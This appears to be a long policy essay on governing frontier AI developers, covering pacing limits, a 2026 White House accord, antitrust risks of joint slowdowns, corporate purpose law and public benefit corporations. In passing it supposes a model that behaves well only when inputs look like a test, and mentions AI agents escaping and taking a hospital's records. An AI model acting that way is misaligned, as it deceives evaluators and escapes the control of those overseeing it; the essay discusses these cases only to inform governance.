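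For a yardstick they turned to an idea of Pachocki's, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If it gave the *N* fragments that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 1/20 would score 20, and one that gave each a probability of 1/5 would score 5, so lower scores mean better prediction. The measure takes little compute and produces a single number that can change in small steps, which suits a limit that moves in stages.

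Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. It can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it any better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models that way.

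These objections seem to rule out using perplexity alone, but not staged limits, which could be based on a set of tests covering hacking, biology and AI research. Companies would find such a set harder to game but also harder to agree on, since each would know which tests favoured its own models.

### The White House accord

The companies have already made one set of promises together, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts six companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and says that Anthropic and the AI chipmaker Nvidia also joined the meeting.

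The accord describes four layers of control: a company's own safety controls, internal audits of those controls, outside audits, and board oversight of all three. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of legislation later.

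Since then the administration has made one of the promises more specific. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The government may also have more leverage than the accord's legal status suggests. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release, and a company that wants its next model approved has a reason to hire auditors on time.

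Even if every signatory complies, the accord only commits companies to check their own work. It sets no level of risk that would stop a release and no limit on pace, so it gives little protection to a company that wants to wait while a rival goes ahead.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Companies could try to fill that gap by agreeing among themselves to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

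An agreement to delay better models looks much like an agreement to limit output. Customers would wait longer for an improved product because its makers had stopped competing to release it first. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI companies would have a far better motive, but they too would be agreeing on how fast to innovate.

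A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to accept "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". The argument for a slowdown, that competition makes companies careless, is uncomfortably close to the engineers' defense. Companies would do better to argue that a safety standard makes customers willing to buy, which counts as a benefit to competition.

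On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so even a claim that is unlikely to succeed can worry a company with a hundred million customers.

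The subscribers will have to show an agreement. Similar behavior by competitors isn't enough under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), and executives who each say publicly that AI is moving too fast may simply share an opinion. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators looks more like one company accepting another's proposal, but letting evaluators in does not in itself delay a product.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share a method for detecting deception in models without a waiver. An agreement not to train larger models until March would be much riskier legally, and few lawyers would advise a company to make one on a chief executive's assurance alone.

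Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is a precedent for a waiver. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised, and the government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But according to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, most of the antitrust experts who answered the chamber's question opposed a formal exemption for AI and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to withdraw if companies abuse it, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or courts.

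### Which forms of cooperation are safest

A company takes the least antitrust risk when it decides alone, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. A conditional offer to pause, which Anthropic has also made, may be useful for safety but could carry more risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted them. Making such an offer to governments is less legally risky than making it to rivals.

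Companies can also lobby together with little antitrust risk. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), courts have generally protected joint efforts to persuade the government to pass a law, even one that would reduce competition. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement fits this protection well because it is an appeal to the government.

Companies can also cooperate on technical work by sharing information about security flaws, publishing safety research and developing common tests, especially if an independent body handles the data and each company remains free to decide what to release and when. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. The antitrust risk grows if the companies also exchange training schedules, prices or product plans.

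A common safety standard is riskier, because it can keep a product off the market. It is easier to defend if it sets a result, such as protecting model weights against a certain kind of thief, and lets each company decide how and when to reach it. OpenAI's staged limits would be harder to defend, because competitors would be agreeing on how good their products may be. An agreement on release dates, computing power or the length of a pause is the riskiest, but it would also relieve the pressure to rush most directly.

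The White House's approval would not necessarily protect such an agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. The accord itself carries little antitrust risk, since companies that audit their own work are not limiting what they sell. If its signatories added a limit on pace, they would need a statute that either authorised the agreement or imposed the limit directly. A direct limit would not require the companies to agree on anything and would also bind developers that had refused to sign.

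## The case for changing what companies are legally for

Supporters of purpose reform doubt that statutes can keep up with AI. Officials can only write rules about dangers they already know about, and the first people to notice a new danger in a model usually work for the company that built it. On this view, the law should allow or require those people to act on what they see.

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model behaves well only when its inputs look like a test. The model has passed every test the regulations require, so the company can legally release it, and no official knows enough to object. The company's decision whether to release it then depends on what its directors think their job is.

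McDonnell and Rozenshtein give other reasons to doubt that regulation will be enough. Regulators may understand AI even less than they understand other industries, which makes regulatory capture (regulation coming to serve the industry it governs) more likely. Governments may also want powerful AI for their armed forces, which would give them a motive to leave some of the most dangerous work unregulated.

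The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should pursue profit and leave social problems to governments and private individuals. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes Hart and Zingales's reply that avoiding a harm is often much cheaper than undoing it. Leaving coal unburned, for instance, costs less than removing its pollution from the air. The reply seems even stronger for AI, because a shareholder who earns an extra $1,000 from a hasty release cannot use the money to get back model weights that a thief has copied.

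Colin Mayer, an Oxford economist, has developed this into a general theory of the company. In *Prosperity* (2018) and later work, he argues that companies exist to solve the problems of people and planet profitably, and should not profit from causing them. He wants company law to require each company to state its purpose and its directors to follow it. The British Academy's *Principles for Purposeful Business* (2019), which came from a programme Mayer led, adds that directors should owe particularly high duties to the public where their companies perform important public functions. An AI developer whose models help to run hospitals and power grids would be an obvious candidate for such duties. But much depends on how a company words its purpose, because "developing AI for the benefit of humanity" is compatible both with releasing a model tomorrow and with waiting two years.

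### Dodge, Revlon and eBay

Whether American law needs this change depends on what it already forbids, and lawyers usually begin with three cases.

*Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919) arose after Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends, although the company had far more money than it needed. He wanted to build a huge new plant and had cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares and made rival cars, sued. Ford testified that the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. The Michigan Supreme Court said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the new plant, saying that "judges are not business experts", and did not make Ford raise his prices. An AI company that delays a model to test it looks more like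 Ford building the plant than Ford withholding the dividend, unless its directors announce that the delay is at the shareholders' expense.

*Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) concerned a cosmetics company that had decided to sell itself. Its board favoured one bidder partly because that bidder had promised to protect the company's noteholders, who were threatening to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors had to get shareholders the best price. Until then, they could consider other groups if doing so also brought some benefit to shareholders. *Revlon* does not require a board to sell whenever someone offers a high price, and in *Paramount v. Time* (1989) the court let Time's directors turn down a high cash offer and keep their own long-term plan. Gadinis's view that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's offer therefore goes further than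 *Revlon*.

In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two controlling shareholders of craigslist, a website that carried most classified advertisements for free, tried to prevent eBay, which owned 28% of the company, from ever gaining control. They adopted a plan that would have sharply diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares, and said they were protecting a culture of public service. Delaware's Court of Chancery struck the plan down because people who choose a for-profit corporation cannot defend it for the sake of a mission that disclaims shareholders' financial benefit. But the court did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements, and the two men had enough votes to keep offering them for free.

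None of the three companies had held back a dangerous product, so the cases apply to AI only by analogy. They suggest that directors can be generous to outsiders if they can link the generosity to shareholders' eventual benefit. Generosity gets directors into legal trouble when they deny that they intend it to benefit shareholders, or when they are already selling the company.

### How the law can matter without a lawsuit

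A narrow prohibition can have wide effects if directors think it is broader than it is. Hart and Zingales argue that boards drift towards profit even without the threat of a takeover, because they believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. Lawyers may encourage this belief, since warning of an unlikely lawsuit is less risky for them than failing to mention it. Legal advice is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often lawyers have dissuaded an AI company from waiting. Some evidence suggests that founders take the law seriously. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that "all the key mechanisms of accountability in corporate law" push directors to put stockholders' finances first. Anthropic's founders presumably believed this, since they created a new structure, though announcing it was also good publicity.

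If the board of an ordinary AI company decided to sell it for cash, *Revlon* would make it hard to reject the highest bidder for planning to close the safety team. OpenAI had more freedom to refuse in February 2025, when a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control and Altman rejected the offer. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and a nonprofit has no shareholders for whom the board must seek the highest price.

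The law also decides when shareholders get a vote, and this can matter more than how selfish they are. Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling to a careless bidder but would give up $5,000 to keep the company careful. If her refusal has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping the takeover, refusing is worth only $5 to her, so she sells. Now suppose the company holds a vote on the same change of policy, and her ballot has the same chance of deciding it. Voting for care still has an expected benefit of $5, but the expected cost is only $1, because she gives up the $1,000 only if her vote is decisive, so she votes for care. Hart and Zingales therefore recommend letting shareholders vote on company policy. This would help only where shareholders care enough about the harm, and an AI company's largest investors may not.

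Pay tied to the share price gives employees and executives a reason to side with investors. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. A stake worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have risen to about $2.8 million. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, outside investors began pulling out of plans to buy employees' shares, so the staff who threatened to resign had a lot of money at stake. They may also have liked Altman, and the chapter describes its account of their motives as speculative.

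A company could instead pay its staff partly in shares tied to safety, giving them more if the company meets its safety goals over three years and fewer if it has accidents. According to the chapter, this has two problems. Safety is hard to measure, so a board that had begun to favour profit could rate the company too generously. Some dangers will also appear only long after the three years have ended.

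Limiting what investors can earn, as OpenAI once did, is not enough either. Weiss imagines a company worth $100 million, owned equally by two shareholders, that is considering a new safety feature. The feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million. An ordinary shareholder expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. But a shareholder whose payout is capped at $50 million would get $50 million if the feature succeeded and $45 million if it failed, so he expects to lose $2.5 million and opposes it. With a cap of $5 million, he would get the same amount either way and have no financial reason to object. A cap can therefore make investors more tolerant of costly precautions, but only if it is well below what they expect to earn, and few investors would accept such a low cap.

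### The business judgment objection

The main objection to purpose reform is that the law already allows almost any safety measure a board is likely to want. Unsafe AI can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter regulation, all of which cost shareholders money. A board that delays a model for these reasons is pursuing long-run value, and under the business judgment rule a court will not second-guess that judgment. Weiss explains that a shareholder challenging the decision would have to show bad faith, or that the decision was so irrational it amounted to waste.

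Courts have accepted quite weak links between a company's decisions and its long-run value. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the team's president refused to install lights for night games, reportedly out of concern for the neighbourhood and a belief that baseball was a daytime sport. An Illinois court dismissed the case, reasoning that a decline in the neighbourhood might hurt attendance in the long run. It did not ask whether the president had considered this. An AI company's board that feared its model might help someone build a weapon would have a much stronger argument that restraint serves the company's long-run value.

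Companies can add protection against shareholder lawsuits by contract. Delaware courts have allowed investors to promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions, provided the promise is narrow and reasonable. According to Weiss, start-up investors rarely sue anyway, because founders are reluctant to take money from a venture capitalist who has sued other founders. He concludes that fear of shareholder lawsuits is "largely overstated" as a reason to choose an unusual corporate form.

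This is a strong objection, but it does not cover every case. Suppose a delay would cost a company $3 billion and remove a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company, worth $200 billion, and do $2 trillion of damage to everyone else. The delay saves shareholders an expected $2 billion, less than it costs them, but it saves the public an expected $20 billion. Directors could not honestly justify the delay as good for long-run shareholder value. They would probably still win in court if they said they were protecting the company's reputation, but if they wrote down their real reason, they would be admitting what Henry Ford admitted. A promise not to sue would not help them either, because it cannot cover a deliberate breach of duty. Weiss also notes that misleading investors about how the company weighs safety against profit could be securities fraud. The law is therefore hardest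 on directors who openly sacrifice profit, even though their promises would do the most to reassure the public and their rivals.

It is hard to say how often this matters. Most precautions that AI companies now debate, such as a six-week delay, are cheap enough to defend as good business, but a pause of a year or more might not be.

### Has anyone sued an AI company for being too careful?

If the law often punished restraint, some shareholder would probably have sued an AI company for being too cautious, but none is known to have done so. The closest thing to a threat came in November 2023, when Reuters reported that some OpenAI investors were considering legal action against the board that had dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, so even that case would not have been directly about caution.

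The subscribers who sued four companies in September over an alleged agreement to slow down did so as customers, under antitrust law. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

Other plaintiffs have complained that AI companies take too little care. In November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative suit accusing the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, of ignoring signs that the company was unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints. That suit is consistent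 with the idea that carelessness can hurt shareholders, but it concerns copyright and privacy, not catastrophic risks.

The lack of suits supports the business judgment objection only weakly. Threats made in private seldom become public, and directors who avoid expensive precautions give shareholders nothing to sue over. Until recently, most of the leading start-ups' investors were also the kind who rarely sue, because they had a reputation among founders to protect. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and someone who buys a few of those shares has no such reputation at stake.

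### Who holds the power

Supporters of reform can accept that shareholders rarely win such cases and still argue that the law matters, because it determines who chooses the directors. In an ordinary corporation, a board that gives up too much profit may be voted out at the next election even if it wins every lawsuit. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders, by contrast, lost much of their case but kept their votes, and the site stayed mostly free.

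But investors would usually keep this power under a new purpose clause too. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that a benefit corporation can use public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that little in the law would stop it. They expect more from arrangements that change who appoints the board. By their reasoning, rewriting a company's purpose does little unless the law also gives someone other than investors the power to vote or sue.

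Even then, as OpenAI's board found in 2023, whoever supplies a start-up's money, computing power or expertise has power over it. Weiss points out that directors who care only about the public might still give way if the company would otherwise fail. They may also know less about the technology than the founders they supervise, and so miss the dangers they are meant to catch. Such arrangements have a short, poor record. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever let guardians of a mission override investors. One failed spectacularly, OpenAI has already been through a crisis, and Anthropic has not yet been tested on the stock market.

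Weiss also doubts that reform is necessary, because founders can already give safety-minded outsiders a veto by contract, and since 2024 Delaware's corporate statute has expressly allowed many such agreements. But his own account of the drawbacks suggests why few founders do so. Venture capitalists look at dozens of companies for each investment, and an unusual structure gives them a reason to move on. Famous founders can insist on one anyway, though OpenAI's investors pushed harder against its structure as the company needed more of their money. Large public-market investors may react similarly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public-benefit status.

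A law that imposed the same structure on every AI developer would remove much of this disadvantage, since investors could no longer avoid the structure by choosing a rival. They could still invest in another industry or country.

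## Requiring AI developers to be public benefit corporations

A legislature that wanted to require the same corporate structure of every AI developer would probably start with the public benefit corporation (PBC), which Delaware law has allowed since 2013.

### What Delaware requires of a PBC

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. Its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

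The public benefit a company names does not have to concern safety. It can be artistic, literary or religious, so an AI developer could choose to promote poetry, though its directors would still have to consider the people its models might hurt. A company can also reword its benefit. Anthropic's 2021 certificate included the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026), which later versions replaced.

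The statute gives directors generous protection. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. Owning shares does not in itself create a conflict of interest, so a director with $1 billion of Anthropic stock could vote to release a model early, hoping to raise the share price, and still count as disinterested. Delaware also lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A stockholder who proved that the directors had balanced badly might therefore win a court order, but probably not damages.

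At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about how it did, and an assessment of that progress. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require that.

Delaware has made it easier for companies both to adopt PBC status and to give it up. In 2013 an ordinary corporation needed the approval of 90% of its shares to become a PBC, and a PBC needed two-thirds to stop being one. Delaware cut the 90% to two-thirds in 2015. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on special votes and on appraisal, the right of dissenting stockholders to have a court price their shares, but the legislature removed those rules in 2020. Either change now follows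 the ordinary procedure for amending a certificate, in which the board proposes the amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. At Anthropic the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would be enough to approve it, unless the certificate requires more. But the board would have to propose it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

### Who could sue Anthropic's directors

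Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. The statute creates no duty that other people affected by a PBC can enforce, so some reformers want a wider right to sue.

In a private PBC, the stockholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported an offer price of $83 a share in November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, so the $2 million limit applies, and the number of shares needed is

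$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100.

Listing its shares cut the stake needed to sue Anthropic by a factor of 15,000, to about one 750,000th of the company. Stockholders can pool their holdings, so 241 people who each held $8,300 worth of stock (100 shares) would qualify.

Two details make such a suit harder to bring than the $2 million threshold alone would. The $2 million is measured on the day the stockholders sue, so if a disaster had halved the share price, they would need twice as many shares. In a derivative suit, they must also normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so campaigners could not buy shares after a reckless release and then sue over it.

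Stockholders who want less caution can also sue. An investor with 24,100 shares could claim that the company gave too little weight to stockholders' financial interests when it chose a long delay. A court would judge that decision by the same lenient test it would apply if an investor sued the company for being reckless, and either investor would probably lose.

### Anthropic's fund and its benefit report

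The PBC form mainly lets directors be openly generous. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund that might make large donations or pay particular groups of people directly. At the valuation of the public offering, 5% would be worth about $75 billion. Directors of an ordinary corporation could hardly set aside that much for the public without claiming that shareholders would eventually benefit. But the statute did not require the fund, and a PBC that gave nothing away could also comply. Anthropic also wholly owns the fund, so the company keeps control of the committed shares.

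The fund does little for restraint and may work against it. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline. Directors who regard the fund as a public benefit would then have reason to pursue faster growth for the public's benefit as well as for private gain.

Anthropic's reporting goes beyond what Delaware requires, because the company publishes its report and promises a new one every year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* assesses progress towards five goals and closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that aid workers in Burkina Faso used Anthropic's model Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. She also writes that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely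 used software. These are real benefits, but they come from people using the product, and an ordinary software company could report similar ones to its investors. These examples don't help a reader judge whether Anthropic gave up enough revenue for safety.

The pillars can also conflict. On Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page, one pillar is that developers can build and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms, and another is that democracies hold the lead in AI. Delaying a model to study its faults would serve the first but might set back the second. Neither pillar includes a date or a number. Delaware does not require a company to explain how its directors settled such a conflict, what a delay cost, or which precautions they rejected as too expensive. Stockholders would need those facts to judge how the directors balanced safety against profit.

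Another goal is for AI developers everywhere to follow safe practices, with regulation to enforce them. Anthropic therefore counts industry-wide rules as part of the public benefit it exists to promote.

### Proposals to require more

Few reformers have asked for a law that would simply require every AI developer to become a PBC. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's idea of reserving AI development for companies with strong safety governance is similar, but they have doubts about benefit purposes, so an ordinary PBC might not qualify.

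The Accountable Capitalism Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in 2018 and Congress never passed, is the best-known American model for a compulsory corporate purpose, though it isn't specific to AI. Companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue would have needed a federal charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. Their directors would have had to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders, a duty Warren borrowed from state benefit corporation laws. Shareholders could have sued directors who neglected this duty. Employees would have elected at least 40% of the board. If a company repeatedly and egregiously broke the law, a state attorney general could have asked the office to revoke its charter.

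The bill would need changes to suit AI. Its revenue threshold would cover a supermarket chain but not a start-up that spent two years training its first model with nothing to sell. A threshold in computing power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would fit better. And because a company could lose its charter only for illegal conduct, it would keep the charter after a careless but lawful model release.

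It is also unclear whether directors elected by employees would vote for restraint. More than 1,200 staff of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". But according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to leave in November 2023 unless Sam Altman returned, and they rejected the charge that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety.

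Fan and Nguyen, both law professors, think the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have created conflicts without securing safety. They cite the May 2024 resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI. They would amend state corporate law to require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would track risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require periodic audits. They modelled it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies.

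The proposal lacks the standards and enforcement that support audit committees. An American audit committee hires the outside auditor, who checks the accounts against published standards, and a stock exchange can remove a company that doesn't have such a committee. AI safety has no equivalent standards, and Fan and Nguyen name no regulator or penalty. Their committee could recommend a delay, but the full board could refuse. They also suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association publish a list of candidates, which would give investors' representatives a role in choosing who checks the companies those investors fund. If "start-up" has its usual meaning, the rule also would not cover Google.

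*AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (Marquis, 2025) calls AI companies' use of the PBC form "ethics-washing" and asks states to make the form's requirements stricter. A company would have to write measurable goals with deadlines into its governing documents and tie staff bonuses to them. Its board would include directors with verifiable expertise in AI ethics and safety, and a chief ethics officer could halt a product. The company would publish detailed reports every year, and independent experts would audit them.

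| | Who is covered | Main duty | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delaware's current law** | Companies that choose the form | Balance three sets of interests and report every two years | Stockholders with a large enough stake | Usually a court order |
| **Accountable Capitalism Act** | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Consider all affected groups; let employees elect 40% of the board | Shareholders, and a federal office at a state's request | Court action, or loss of the charter for repeated illegal conduct |
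| **Fan and Nguyen** | AI start-ups of any size | Have a committee of three independent safety experts | Nobody named | None named |
| **Marquis** | AI companies that are PBCs | Meet measurable goals and publish audited annual reports | Auditors check, but no regulator is named | Smaller bonuses, but no legal penalty named |

### What compulsion would change

Marquis's stricter rules would probably work only if AI developers had to be public benefit corporations (PBCs). If the form stayed optional, a company that disliked the new duties could give up its PBC status, as xAI did in May 2024. Outsiders may not notice the change, since Marquis's essay still described xAI as a PBC fourteen months later.

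Requiring AI developers to be public benefit corporations would also end the disadvantage a company faces when it adopts the form and its competitors don't. But requiring the form as it stands would change nothing at Anthropic or OpenAI, which already have it. It would affect companies such as Alphabet and Meta, where AI is one business among several.

The law would also have to specify which company in a corporate group it covers. Suppose it covered only a wholly owned subsidiary that trains the models. As the only stockholder, the parent would be the only one who could sue the subsidiary's directors for neglecting their balancing duty, and the parent appointed them. To have much effect, the law would have to cover the parent or let somebody else sue.

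A single state would have difficulty imposing the PBC form. American courts generally judge directors' duties by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, and a company can change that state, as Tesla did when it reincorporated from Delaware to Texas in 2024. If Delaware alone made the form compulsory, AI developers could reincorporate elsewhere without moving their staff. A federal charter like Warren's would avoid this problem.

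### Writing a stricter duty

Even a federal mandate would leave open how much safety is enough. Take again the $3 billion delay that removes a 1% chance of disaster, saving the company an expected $2 billion and the public an expected $20 billion. If directors count a dollar of public harm at a weight *w*, they should wait when

2 + 20*w* > 3,

or when *w* is above 0.05. Directors who count the public's losses at 4 cents on the dollar would release the model, and directors who count them at 6 cents would hold it back. Delaware's statute sets no weight, so both boards could say that they had balanced.

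A legislature could require directors to weigh deaths and damage outside the company equally with the company's own losses, which would settle this example easily. But the directors could then dispute the probability of disaster. If they thought the delay would remove only a 0.1% chance of disaster, the expected savings would be $0.2 billion for the company and $2 billion for the public. The total is less than the $3 billion cost of the delay, so even directors who gave the public full weight would release the model. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, and a court would be reluctant to replace the board's estimate with its own.

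A stricter law could instead regulate how directors make decisions. Before each major release, they might have to obtain a written risk estimate from staff who don't report to the chief executive, consider at least one delay or added safeguard, and record their reasons if they reject it. Judges are better at checking whether a board followed such steps than at assessing AI risks. But a determined board could complete the paperwork and release the model anyway.

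The law could also forbid directors from approving the release of a model that fails a set test, even if the release would be profitable. This would stop a reckless board, but someone would have to write the test and keep it up to date, which is also the main difficulty with safety standards. As a purpose duty becomes more precise, it becomes more like an industry-wide rule that directors are the first to enforce.

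### Directors who answer to everyone

Critics of broader duties have long argued that directors who must serve many groups cannot be held accountable by any of them. Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, warned in 1932 against weakening the duty to shareholders before anyone had devised clear and enforceable duties to others. In *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote that a manager told to serve two masters "has been freed of both and is answerable to neither".

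AI makes this objection stronger because the public has an interest on both sides of most decisions. Directors can justify releasing a model early by citing the software flaws it will help fix, or justify waiting by citing the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. Both choices are consistent with a duty to balance competing interests, so a judge applying that duty would have little reason to condemn either.

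But the objection assumes that courts hold directors with a single duty closely accountable, and under the business judgment rule they seldom do. Shareholders control directors mainly through votes and the share price, and they keep both in a PBC. If Congress made Alphabet a PBC, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold most of its votes, could still replace the board. The more likely failure is therefore that directors would keep serving investors and say they had balanced investors' interests against those of others. A duty limited to severe harm to outsiders would make that harder, particularly if someone without a stake in the company's profits could enforce it.

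## Duties owed to the public and a wider right to sue

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider the people its products might hurt, but only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to do so. Under the Delaware Code, directors also do not have "any duty to any person" merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A reform would have to change both provisions, because if it repealed only the limit on who can sue, a hospital that lost its records to an escaped AI agent could sue but would have no duty to enforce.

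Tallarita considered this gap in an essay on Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. AI companies have tried to protect their boards from investors, but in his view "insulation is not enough", because an independent board can also stray from its purpose. A contract cannot prevent this. It might forbid the company to sell certain assets or give executives stock options, but it cannot specify whom to hire as chief executive or when to fire her. Since the board must keep that discretion, Tallarita wants outsiders to have the legal power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission. He concedes that the problem may have no solution.

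Giving people an incentive to sue is probably harder than giving them the right to sue. A safety group that spends $2 million on a lawsuit and prevents $1 billion of harm to strangers receives none of that benefit.

### A fiduciary duty to everyone

A legislature could make directors fiduciaries of the public, with duties of loyalty and care. A lawyer with one client can be loyal by pursuing that client's interests, but the public has interests on both sides of most AI decisions. Trustees face a smaller version of this problem when a trust pays income to a widow for life and then passes the capital to her children. They must be impartial, but the law leaves them a lot of discretion. A duty to be impartial among eight billion people would leave directors with about as much discretion as Delaware's balancing test does.

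Loyalty also means not profiting from the position. This part of the duty is more precise, and a judge could enforce it without knowing anything about AI. If a trustee has a personal stake in a transaction, a beneficiary can usually have it undone even if the terms were fair. Under Delaware's PBC statute, by contrast, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If the trustees' rule applied to directors, those with large shareholdings could not vote on a release that might raise the share price, and the company would have to leave the decision to directors it paid in cash.

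A duty of care to the public would require directors to find out about the risks before deciding. Delaware already requires some of this inquiry for stockholders' benefit. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), its Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board that never asked for test results might face a similar suit. A board that read bad results and released the model anyway would be harder to hold liable, provided it broke no law.

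Charities are a limited precedent for serving a large and indefinite public. The law makes this workable by tying trustees to a purpose, such as educating blind children, so that they need not satisfy every blind child. A purpose as broad as benefiting humanity would settle few disputes. Individual beneficiaries also generally cannot sue a charity's trustees.

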